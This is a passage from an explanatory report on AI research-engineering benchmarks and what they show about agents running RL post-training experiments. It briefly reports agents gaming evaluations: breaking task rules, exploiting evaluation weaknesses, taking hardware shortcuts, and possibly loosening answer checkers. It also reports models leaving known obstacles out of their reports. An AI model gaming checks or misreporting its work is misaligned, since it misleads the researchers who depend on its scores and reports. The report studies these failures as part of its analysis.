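OpenAI has since replaced the benchmark in its own testing with MLE-Bench Revised, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The new version has 72 problems and is one of five evaluations that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could speed up AI development. OpenAI kept the most informative of the original competitions and replaced the rest with ones from 2025 and 2026, such as the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. Newer problems are less likely to have published solutions in a model's pretraining data.

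The feedback has also changed, because an agent may submit up to three times and use its test-set score from each submission to improve its work. A real Kaggle entrant gets similar feedback from the public leaderboard, but Kaggle decides the medals on separate data. In the GSM8K experiment, the equivalent would be testing three checkpoints on the final test questions and adjusting the training after each. Even an honest agent would end up with a slightly inflated score. The three-submission cap limits this inflation, which could be much larger if submissions were unlimited.

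The scoring no longer uses medals. OpenAI generates a set of strong reference solutions for each problem with a scaffold that uses extra computation. It then runs the model without that scaffold and reports the percentage of reference solutions that the model's solution beats. An agent whose solution beat 120 of 200 reference solutions would score at the 60th percentile.

A score on the revised benchmark therefore compares an agent's solution with other AI-written solutions, and isn't comparable to Disarray's 77.78%. An agent could beat most human teams on a problem and still get a low percentile, because the reference solutions used more computation. OpenAI considers the revised test closer to saturation than the original but better at telling models apart.

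Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is the first model it has deployed externally to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The rating covers AI self-improvement as a whole, so it doesn't show how well the model does on Kaggle problems.

### Medical imaging: ReX-MLE

The same kind of agent did much worse on *ReX-MLE* (2025), a set of 20 challenges from medical-imaging competitions. Like MLE-bench, it requires the agent to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions within limits on time and computing power. The tests used three scaffolds, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile compared with human entrants, at or near the bottom of the leaderboard.

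All three scaffolds appear in OpenAI's table, where R&D-Agent with GPT-5 won medals in 35.1% of attempts. Medical images alone can't explain the difference, because MLE-bench Lite has several such tasks, including detecting melanoma and finding misplaced catheters in X-rays. Chan and colleagues chose competitions with clear problem statements, clean data and well-defined metrics. ReX-MLE's agents failed because they lacked specialist knowledge and their engineering was weak. These models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra might do far better. But a high medal rate may not carry over to a field with its own file formats and habits, such as RL post-training.

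### What carries over to an RL experiment

Data handling is the skill that carries over most directly to RL experiments. An agent that wins Kaggle medals can usually load an unfamiliar dataset, find the column it needs and write output in the required format. *FML-bench* (2025), a rival benchmark of eight research tasks, argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines and submission formats may draw attention away from core machine learning. But this emphasis is useful to someone delegating an RL experiment, since much of the work in the GSM8K example is data handling, such as extracting the final number from each reference answer or making sure that both models get identical prompts.

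RL post-training also requires careful validation. An agent needs held-out questions to choose a learning rate or a checkpoint, and it must keep them separate from the questions it uses for the final comparison. Such splits easily go wrong, even in MLE-bench itself. In its speech-recognition task, recordings by the same speaker can appear in both the training and test data, so a model may do well partly by recognising voices. A set of arithmetic problems could have the same fault if the training and test data contained copies of one problem with only the names changed.

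MLE-bench gives weaker evidence that agents can write GPU code than its hardware suggests. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts with one GPU, 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, and Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that it tried to use the second GPU. Some of the Lite datasets are only a few megabytes. Later agents may well use the hardware better, but a medal by itself doesn't show that an agent can fit a language model into memory, let alone divide GPUs between generating answers and training on them.

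Kaggle competitions differ from RL post-training most in their data. A competition supplies fixed examples with fixed labels, and the agent's program learns to predict the labels. A bug usually shows up as a poor validation score after one short run. In GRPO, the training signal comes from reward code that the agent may have written itself. If that code is wrong, the reported reward can rise while the model gets worse at arithmetic. For example, the checker might accept any answer that includes the right number somewhere in a long list. A Kaggle agent never has to check its labels for this kind of error, and none of the 22 Lite competitions involves RL.

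MLE-bench grades only the final predictions, so it also doesn't discourage agents from changing several things at once, a habit seen in the ResearchGym runs.

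## Research engineering compared with human experts: RE-Bench

RE-Bench compares agents with human experts who attempted the same tasks under a time limit. This is a more direct comparison than MLE-bench's, which uses people who entered competitions years earlier, often with older tools. Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, released RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven tasks, which METR calls environments, and 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts, or about ten per environment.

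Each environment has a starting solution, a stronger reference solution and a program that computes a score. The agent or person tries to improve the score as much as possible in the time allowed. No score counts as finishing the task, so a good solution can still be improved.

### The seven environments

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later METR paper that reuses RE-Bench, list the tasks and their scoring:

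| Environment | Task | Score | Training involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script faster without changing what it does | Log of the time to fine-tune on 1,000 examples | Speeds up an existing training run |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a GPU program that computes running totals of a function | Log of the time for 100 billion inputs | None |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) are in the wrong order | Log of the prediction error minus 1.5 | Likely, as part of the repair |
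| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best model size and number of steps for a large training run from much smaller ones | Error of the chosen model plus error of the forecast | Many small runs |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that predicts text without using division or exponentiation | Log of the prediction error minus 1.5 | From scratch |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2 small into a chatbot | Win rate against two other models | Post-training |
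| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | Share of 175 held-out problems solved | None |

*TREX* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that fine-tune models, counts only one of RE-Bench's seven tasks as language-model fine-tuning. The others still involve skills needed for RL experiments. The scaling-law task, for instance, limits experiments to less than a fiftieth of the large run's compute, so the agent has to choose which small runs to do.

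Seconds, prediction errors and win rates can't be averaged directly, so RE-Bench rescales each score *s* using the starting and reference solutions:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

A solution that beats the reference scores above 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the fine-tuning script's runtime from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. The score uses the logarithm of the time, so the normalized score would be ln(300/47)/ln(300/94), or about 1.6. A script that took 168 seconds would score 0.5. The model card describes Gemini's result as double the human-normalised baseline, which fits the halved runtime better than it fits a score of 1.6.

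The logarithm makes late improvements count for more than they would on a linear scale. Halving the runtime from 94 to 47 seconds improves the score by as much as halving it from 300 to 150, although it saves less than a third as many seconds.

### Turning GPT-2 into a chatbot

The GPT-2 environment is the closest of the seven to an RL post-training experiment. The task is to fine-tune GPT-2 small into an effective chatbot. GPT-2 small is a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Qwen3-1.7B.

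A larger model, Llama-3 8B, judges the chatbot's answers against those of the original GPT-2 small and those of a copy trained with SFT on Stanford Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and example answers. The score is the average of the two win rates, so a chatbot that beat the original 90% of the time and the Alpaca model 55% of the time would score 72.5%. If an agent only repeated the Alpaca training, its chatbot would win about half its comparisons with the Alpaca model, so the agent would need a better training method to score much higher.

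One reasonable approach is to start with SFT and then apply GRPO, rewarding answers that a judge prefers to the Alpaca model's. Going straight to RL would be harder because the original GPT-2 would probably lose most of these comparisons, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. A graded reward could help, since losing answers may still differ in quality.

The reward is also less reliable than in the GSM8K example, because there is no answer key for a chatbot's replies. If the judge used for training gave long answers higher scores, RL would teach the model to ramble. Llama-3 8B might also score long answers higher, in which case the final score would rise too, and a researcher would have to read the answers to notice the problem.

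A high score also wouldn't prove that the agent ran RL successfully. The judge evaluates only the finished chatbot's answers, and SFT on better data than Alpaca might produce a good chatbot. Later published scores provide little information about this environment. Google DeepMind left it out of its Gemini 3 Pro tests because it needs internet access, and the pass rates below, from METR's logs, combine it with other tasks.

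### How several short attempts share one time budget

RE-Bench compares people and agents given the same total working time. That time can be split into separate attempts, and RE-Bench counts only the best one. A person's attempt lasts eight hours, so a human score at 32 hours is the best of four attempts rather than the result of one person working for 32 hours.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) divides an agent's 32 hours into 16 attempts of two hours each. To show how the best score would vary from one set of 16 attempts to another, Google DeepMind ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random and took the highest score in each draw.

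Suppose that a two-hour attempt by some agent has an 80% chance of scoring 0.2, a 15% chance of scoring 0.8 and a 5% chance of scoring 1.3. The expected best score rises with the number of attempts:

| Total hours | Attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 16 | 1.06 |
| 128 | 64 | 1.28 |

So an agent that usually scores 0.2 can have a 32-hour score above the reference solution's. However, more two-hour attempts could never raise its score above 1.3, the best it can do in two hours.

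On most tasks, the agent can measure its own score, so it can pick its best attempt. The agent can't see its score in the scaling-law environment, so Google DeepMind uses the average there instead of the maximum.

Running 16 agents and keeping the best result makes sense when a researcher wants the fastest script. But the length-penalty experiment is meant to measure how much the penalty changes accuracy and answer length. Keeping the attempt with the largest difference would favour lucky runs and so exaggerate the effect.

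### Why humans overtook agents in 2024

In the original tests, with a total time budget of two hours, agents scored higher than the human experts. At eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead. At 32 hours, the humans scored about twice as high as the best agents.

People start slowly because they have to understand the task. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of human attempts on METR's tasks and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. An agent can read the instructions and write a first solution within minutes, so after two hours it may have tested several ideas while a person is still on the first.

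With more time, a person can build on what they've already learned. They might find at hour three that data loading is the bottleneck and use that for the next five hours. An agent that starts again every two hours has to rediscover it. Giving it one long attempt would avoid this, but agents of that period made poor use of long attempts. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs across METR's wider set of tasks. OpenAI's o1 had abandoned the task too early in 16 of 32 failures, and an older GPT-4 model had kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31. Humans overtook o1 in a similar way on PaperBench.

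A new model could raise its scores by getting more done in the first two hours or by making better use of each additional hour. Getting more done early would move the crossing point later but might not remove it. Making better use of additional hours matters more for an overnight RL experiment, where the agent must use what it saw in the first training run to set up the next.

### Scores since 2024

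METR has since run many newer models on these tasks and published the logs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles the results as a pass rate for each model. A run passes if its score reaches the average of the human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. These are some of the 2024 models and some of the later ones:

| Model | Runs passed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 |
| o1-preview | 1.2 |
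| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9.2 |
| o3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5 | 38.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4 |

Opus 4.6's pass rate is consistent with 38 passes in 39 runs. In 2024, the best model in the table passed fewer than one run in ten.

The order of the other models is less certain. GPT-5.3-Codex is newer than GPT-5 but has a lower rate, and each model had few runs. The tests also changed in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 tasks from the larger collection that includes RE-Bench and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. It also switched to different evaluation software, and in a comparison of five models, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software.

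Some models may not have been tested on all seven environments. About 3% of the model and environment pairs on the Stanford page have no result. METR's revised collection also has only five tasks of eight hours or more with measured human times, down from six. A few passes could also be illegitimate, since agents sometimes broke the rules of METR's tasks.

Google DeepMind reports normalized scores instead. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27 in February 2026. The Gemini 3 Pro tests covered five environments, leaving out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks. Gemini 3 Pro improved most over the Gemini 2.5 models on the scaling-law task and the fine-tuning script, where it scored about twice as high.

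These are no longer the strongest models, but with Opus 4.6 at 97%, pass rates have little room to rise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even its expanded collection as nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5, summarised in METR (2026), included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly.

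### What pass rates leave out

A pass rate measures how often an agent's runs reach a threshold, but not how far above or below it they score. Suppose the threshold is the average human score on a task, 0.6. An agent that scores 0.61 every time has a pass rate of 100%. An agent that scores 0.55 half the time and 1.8 the other half has a pass rate of only 50%, but its average score is almost twice as high. Someone who wants a reliable assistant might prefer the first agent, while someone who can run several attempts and keep the best would prefer the second.

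The bar can also be lower than "human expert" suggests, because it's an average that includes failed human attempts. If five people scored 0 and five scored 1, an agent would need only 0.5 to pass, well behind every person who made progress. Opus 4.6's 97% therefore means that it nearly always reached the average score of eight-hour human attempts. It doesn't show that the model would beat the best of four human attempts, the standard by which humans were ahead at 32 hours in 2024.

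Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of METR's runs but averaged slightly above the reference solutions in Google DeepMind's tests. The two evaluations used different sets of tasks and possibly different scaffolds, but Google DeepMind's use of the best of 16 attempts could explain much of the gap by itself. An agent with a 35% chance of passing a task would pass at least once in 16 independent attempts about 99.9% of the time. METR's pass rate is closer to what a researcher could expect from leaving one agent alone with one experiment.

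### Seven tasks, with public instructions

RE-Bench's seven tasks can't represent all of research engineering, and repeated runs don't solve the problem, because a model that is good at writing GPU code will have that advantage in every run of the kernel task. METR accepts that this makes individual results uncertain. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's result, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's score. They also combine RE-Bench with 163 other tasks, although most of those are much shorter.

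*REE* (Xuan, 2026), a larger benchmark with a similar design, has since produced similar results. It tests agents on 100 problems from active scientific research, each with a starting solution, an expert solution and a 12-hour limit. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, both within two hours on average. These results make it unlikely that the high RE-Bench scores are peculiar to its seven tasks.

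Contamination is harder to rule out. RE-Bench's task instructions are public, and newer models may have seen solutions in training. METR withholds most of the other tasks in its collection for this reason. As a check on its wider results, METR gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five recent issues from a private code repository. The results were consistent with the models' scores on METR's other tasks when METR measured difficulty by how long outside contractors took. This is weak evidence about whether Opus 4.6 had seen a solution to the GPT-2 task, because the check covered only five software issues and three older models.

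Some familiarity with known solutions is not a big problem for an RL experiment. Xuan found that the agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods, which is what a researcher who asks for a standard GRPO run wants. Contamination matters more if the researcher treats the score as evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar failures.

### Experts who were new to the task

The human experts were skilled, but they hadn't seen the tasks before. Someone who has worked on a codebase for months is much faster. In METR's test with the private repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix needed changes before anyone could use it.

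Kwa and colleagues conclude that their human completion times best represent how long a capable person with little background on the project would take. Beating the RE-Bench experts is therefore good evidence that an agent can get started on an unfamiliar training script. It's weaker evidence that the agent would beat a researcher who wrote the script and knows, for instance, that the answer checker fails on fractions.

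The human experts could, however, use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than they would have achieved alone. Those tools have improved a great deal since 2024, so the original human scores are a poor guide to what an expert can do now.

In a pilot study described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a task much like the one in RE-Bench, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was already near the top of the pass/fail scale, so a better model can still save a researcher a lot of time after pass rates stop rising.

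### Clear scores and quick feedback

RE-Bench's scoring may be the feature that most favours agents. A program scores every task, so an agent that makes the fine-tuning script faster, for example, can confirm the gain in minutes and try something else. Much research has no such quick, automatic measure of progress.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether clear scoring made their results misleading. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment changed during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but their scores improved at a similar rate on both. METR therefore argues that clear scoring inflates the level of performance but doesn't create the trend. This evidence is limited because even the messy tasks had automatic scoring.

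METR's later work suggests that the difference persists. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents the more open problem of discovering a training technique as good as one in a recent paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

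A small RL experiment falls between these cases. The researcher has already chosen the method, and accuracy on GSM8K is easy to compute. But the agent must judge without a score whether its two training runs differ only in the length penalty, and whether a shorter answer has lost a necessary step. RE-Bench's scaling-law task comes closest to testing this kind of judgment, because the agent must commit to a prediction without seeing how good it is.

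## Speeding up and debugging training over many hours

The fine-tuning script in RE-Bench takes minutes to run, whereas a GRPO run can take most of a night. An agent supervising such a run has to make it fast enough to finish, and find the fault if the model isn't learning. OpenAI tests these two skills separately, in the same set of evaluations as MLE-Bench Revised and PostTrainBench Lite. It introduced the set in 2026 with its GPT-5.6 models. One of the older tests the set replaced was nearly saturated, and another included problems that turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions.

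### Pretraining a small model in less time

OpenAI's NanoGPT evaluation gives an agent one H100 GPU and a script that pretrains a small language model. The agent has to change the script so that the model reaches a target perplexity sooner. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, in this case text held out from training, so lower is better. The reward is the share of the original training time that the agent saves:

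$$\text{reward} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clamp turns negative values into 0, so a slower script scores the same as an unchanged one. If the original script takes 60 minutes and the agent's version takes 24, the reward is (60 − 24)/60 = 0.6. A score of 100% would require training to take no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which in this example would mean reaching the target in about 16.6 minutes, or 3.6 times as fast as the original.

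Later speedups add less to the score on this scale than on RE-Bench's logarithmic one. Cutting the time from 60 minutes to 30 scores 50%, but halving it again to 15 adds only 25 percentage points. Two strong agents can therefore have similar scores even though their scripts run at quite different speeds. A script that scores 72% is 3.6 times as fast as the original, and one that scores 80% is five times as fast.

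OpenAI shows the models' scores in a chart, and its text gives only their order. GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model Terra improved substantially on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra outperformed Sol.

The human score of 72.38% appears to come from a NanoGPT Speedrun record set on 19 November 2024, since OpenAI links to that record's log. People have trained the model faster since then, so an agent that beat this score would not necessarily beat the current human record. The log is also public, so a newer model may have learned some of the tricks in pretraining.

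Agents were much weaker at this kind of work in 2025. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave them the script behind one speedrun record and asked them to match the next record. The best agents recovered 46% of the human speedup, even with hints about what the human had changed. If the record had fallen from 10 minutes to 8, for example, a 46% recovery would be a script that took about 9.1 minutes. OpenAI's percentage measures time saved from a fixed baseline, not progress toward a known human result, so the two aren't comparable.

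OpenAI has another speed test, KernelGen 1P, in which the agent writes low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware. Public code probably helps less there than on an H100. OpenAI describes Astra's performance as strong and warns of shortcuts such as doing the computation on the host machine instead of the chip.

### Making an RL run faster without changing the experiment

OpenAI cautions that the NanoGPT task is small and doesn't show that a model could design or operate a frontier-scale pretraining run. Scale matters less for an experiment like the GSM8K one. But unlike pretraining, an RL run has to spend time generating answers as well as training on them.

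Suppose a ten-hour GRPO run spends eight hours generating answers and two hours updating the weights. Under OpenAI's formula, making the updates twice as fast would save one hour and earn a reward of 0.1, while making generation twice as fast would save four hours and earn 0.4. An agent that has learned to speed up pretraining may know a great deal about weight updates but little about generation.

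The easiest ways to speed up generation also tend to change the experiment. Lowering the maximum answer length from 1,000 tokens to 300 would save a lot of time, but it would cut off the long answers that the length-penalty experiment is meant to study. Using four answers per question instead of eight would leave more groups without a learning signal. The NanoGPT evaluation allows changes to the training recipe as long as the model reaches the target, but in the RL experiment the researcher has already fixed most of the recipe, and the agent needs to ask before changing it.

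A target reward would also be easier to reach dishonestly than a target perplexity, because the agent could loosen the answer checker, perhaps without realising this was wrong.

### Debugging 41 real research experiments

OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. The bugs originally took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI doesn't describe them individually, but it says the agent has to search a large codebase, inspect an experiment and identify the likely cause of a failure. OpenAI chose debugging partly because it expects early progress there. The work requires sifting through a lot of information, but not building new infrastructure.

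The evaluation also includes six tasks related to alignment auditing. In these, the agent has to rediscover misbehaviour by a model, or a faulty training environment, that OpenAI found in a real experiment. The agent isn't told what to look for. These tasks are probably the most relevant to RL, where a faulty environment might reward the model for the wrong thing.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41 tasks. OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but places it below its indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. It says the models still solve only some of the difficult problems that take experienced researchers hours or days. The score is also imprecise because there are so few tasks. Each task is worth 2.4 percentage points, and treating the 41 as a random sample of research bugs gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way.

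GPT-6.2 Astra's later High rating doesn't show how many of the 41 bugs it can fix. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, did not reach the High threshold.

Mowshowitz also quotes a finding that matters more for unattended work. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If part of the GSM8K data failed to load and the agent trained on the rest, the researcher would need to know, but an agent with a good debugging score might still not mention it.

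There is also some evidence from real use. The Decoder describes an OpenAI presentation about how GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model, on a researcher's instructions. The prompt covered training configurations, the choice of GPUs, launching scripts and verifying the run. Sol also beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points overall on OpenAI's self-improvement evaluations. Post-training Luna is in some ways more impressive than a benchmark task, but Sol presumably worked with training code that OpenAI's staff had already debugged, which an agent asked to write a GRPO program from scratch would not have.

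### When the reward does not rise

A faulty RL script often runs without an error message, and several unrelated faults can produce nearly the same graph of a reward that doesn't rise. These are some that could affect the GSM8K experiment:

| What the agent sees | Possible cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is zero from the first step | The checker can't find the final answer | Run it on a few correct answers in the requested format |
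| Reward is near zero and most answers have the maximum length | Generation stops before the model gives its answer | Read ten answers and count how many are cut off |
| Reward stays at its starting level | The program that generates answers is still using the original weights | Compare its weights with the newest checkpoint |
| Reward falls steadily | The advantage has the wrong sign | Do one update and see whether the correct answers became more probable |
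| Reward moves very little and most groups are silent | The questions are too hard or too easy | Measure the base model's solve rate on 100 questions |

Each of these checks takes minutes. An agent that skips them and restarts the whole run with a different learning rate may need hours to learn that the learning rate wasn't the problem. It could repeat this mistake two or three times in a night.

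OpenAI's debugging score is encouraging because the bugs took skilled people a long time to find. But most debugging tasks begin after someone has decided there is a bug. An agent left alone with an RL run has to notice the problem itself, and a flat reward isn't always a sign of one, since a slow start may be normal on difficult questions.

### Where long runs gain and lose progress

A final score doesn't show whether an agent lost hours to a bug or found a good solution and then spoiled it. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such events in the work of seven models on 36 tasks from AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks. Each task has a correct but deliberately poor starting solution, an expert's reference solution and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. A program scores the agent's work from 0 to 1.

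Seven of the tasks involve developing models, 15 optimising systems, ten solving puzzles and four writing GPU programs in CUDA. Each model attempted every task three times, for 756 runs in total, all using Claude Code as the scaffold. Model use cost about $100,000. The seven models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than GPT-6 Astra.

The agents had to save a version of their work after each round of changes. Li and colleagues used the scores of these versions, together with the logs, to calculate three measures:

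- Solution framing measures how high the best score so far has climbed in the early, middle and late parts of the run. An agent does well by finding a strong approach early.
- Execution measures whether each saved version runs and, where the task checks this, gives correct output. Code errors on the way to that version reduce the credit.
- Feedback control measures how much of the best score survives to the end. If a change lowers the score, it also measures how fully and quickly the agent recovers.

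Suppose an agent saves five versions that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. All five run without errors, so execution is perfect. Solution framing is based on the best score so far, which stays at 0.7 from the third version on, despite the later drop. Feedback control is weaker, because the agent regained only two-thirds of the drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and finished with 86% of its best score.

Fixed rules produce all three measures, so no model has to judge the quality of the agent's reasoning. However, a short run can score high on feedback control because nothing went wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.920 on feedback control and GPT-5.5 scored 0.858, but Gemini 3.1 Pro saved an average of only 2.5 scored versions per run, compared with GPT-5.5's ten, and recovered less well when its score fell. GPT-5.5's record is more informative for a long RL run because it includes more setbacks.

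### Model development: code that runs, progress that slips away

Of the four task categories, model development had the highest execution score (0.985) and the lowest feedback control score (0.743). CUDA tasks were nearly the reverse, with 0.850 for execution and 0.924 for feedback control. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents developing models can easily produce changes that run, but have trouble keeping their improvements.

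Much of the difference is probably because mistakes are harder to notice in training. A mistake in a CUDA program often prevents it from compiling or makes its output wrong, so the agent finds out at once. A training script with a bad learning rate still runs and saves a model, but the model is worse. Training is also noisy. If each version is scored from a new training run, the agent's best score may be partly luck, and some of the later decline would happen even if the agent made no mistakes.

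Both problems are worse in RL. Nearly every faulty GRPO script would pass an execution test, as the ResearchGym runs suggested, and the reward fluctuates from one batch of questions to the next. An agent might see the average reward fall from 0.62 to 0.58, conclude that its last change was harmful and undo it, when the second batch was just harder. Scoring the checkpoints from before and after the change on the same few hundred validation questions would help it decide more reliably.

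Fairly simple changes to the scaffold also helped on some tasks. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to revise the scaffold for LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models, over four rounds. The revised scaffold included instructions to save each verified improvement, put risky changes in separate versions and restore the best version before finishing. After every five new versions, it also prompted the agent to consider whether progress had stalled and a larger change was needed. The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for the revision and by 0.06 on the other system-optimisation tasks, but did not clearly improve in the other categories.

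Most of these rules would still make sense in an RL experiment, where checkpoints are easy to keep. The agent should choose the best checkpoint to restore by validation accuracy, not by accuracy on the final test questions, and apply the same rule to the models trained with and without the length penalty.

### What agents carry over from earlier hours

A long run lets the agent learn from its own failures. To measure this, Li and colleagues stopped runs near the midpoint and continued each in two ways. In one, the agent kept its memory and notes. In the other, a fresh copy of the agent received the same half-finished solution with the notes and code comments removed. They then compared the next version of the solution each agent produced.

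Six of the seven models did better with their memory, with gains from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Memory helped Kimi-K2.7-Code on more tasks than it hurt, but the model lost 0.013 on average because a few of its unfinished versions scored zero. In the successful cases, agents avoided known dead ends and reused settings that had worked.

In some runs, though, the agent kept relying on a wrong conclusion stored in its memory. In RL debugging, for example, an agent might test the answer checker only on whole numbers, conclude in the first hour that it works, and then spend the night adjusting the learning rate while the checker rejects every answer with a decimal point. A researcher could ask the agent to record the evidence for each conclusion, or give the problem to a fresh agent when the first one is stuck.

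Lessons from one task also sometimes helped with another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored zero in 13 of 57 runs without such lessons and in none with them. The lessons, which it had written itself, were mostly about checking constraints, verifying results and returning to an earlier version when a change failed. These habits would also help in an RL run.

### Consistency separated the models more than their best work

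The avg@3 score is the average over three runs of a task, and best@3 is the highest of the three. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on avg@3 but only 0.122 apart on best@3. The weaker models could often find a competitive solution, but less reliably.

A single failure can produce this pattern. If one agent scores 0.75 three times and another scores 0.75, 0.75 and 0, both have a best@3 of 0.75, but their averages are 0.75 and 0.50. Changing the scaffold had a similar effect in the tests. Kimi's average rose by 0.055 when it used its developer's scaffold instead of Claude Code, while no model's best@3 varied by more than 0.035 between scaffolds.

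For tasks with a reliable automatic score, repeated attempts can make up for inconsistency. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $16.50 per run, compared with $89.90 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's best@3 was 0.772, while Opus averaged 0.739. Three GPT-5.5 runs therefore cost a little over half as much as one Opus run, and the best of the three scored higher on average.

Like RE-Bench's best-of-several scores, this strategy doesn't suit the length-penalty experiment, which needs an accurate estimate rather than a high score. Avg@3 is therefore more relevant than best@3, and a large gap between a model's two scores is a reason to inspect its logs more closely.

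### Three novel solutions in 252

Li and colleagues also asked whether the agents had invented anything. They took the best of the three runs for each model on each task, which gave 252 solutions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. They reviewed by hand every solution that Claude had labelled novel, and kept the label for only three, one each from GLM-5.2, Kimi and LongCat-2.0. None of these models was among the highest scoring. Kimi's solution predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the image was moving and correcting the errors.

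The largest category was the 111 solutions that combined several established techniques. Another 16 exploited weaknesses in the evaluation, and half of those came from GPT-5.5. Because the manual review covered only the solutions labelled novel, the other counts depend on the classifying model's labels.

Agents don't need to invent techniques to run GRPO on GSM8K, but their habit of combining techniques could cause problems. If the reward isn't rising, an agent might add a stage of SFT, change the learning rate and discard silent groups all at once. The reward may then rise even though the agent hasn't found the bug. If the agent makes those changes only to the model with the length penalty, comparing it with the other model no longer isolates the penalty's effect.

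## Post-training a small model from start to finish: PostTrainBench

Each AutoLab task starts with working code, even if it performs badly. PostTrainBench provides a base model and a target test but no training code, data or settings, so the agent must build the whole process itself. Rank and colleagues published the PostTrainBench paper in March 2026, when the leaderboard was already public. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI*, the paper was accepted at ICML and won the best paper award at a workshop on self-improving AI.

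### Four base models and seven target tests

The base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In each run, the agent gets one of them, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and has to raise the model's score on one of seven tests:

- GSM8K, the arithmetic problems used in the length-penalty example
- AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers
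- HumanEval, which requires a model to complete Python functions from their descriptions
- BFCL, on function calling, which requires a model to write a correct call to a given function, with exactly the right values
- ArenaHard-Writing, on creative writing
- HealthBench-Easy, 245 medical conversations of at least five turns

A program can check the answers to the first five tests, while GPT-5-mini grades the last two. The four models and seven tests make 28 pairings, and the leading agents attempted each pairing three times, for 84 runs per agent.

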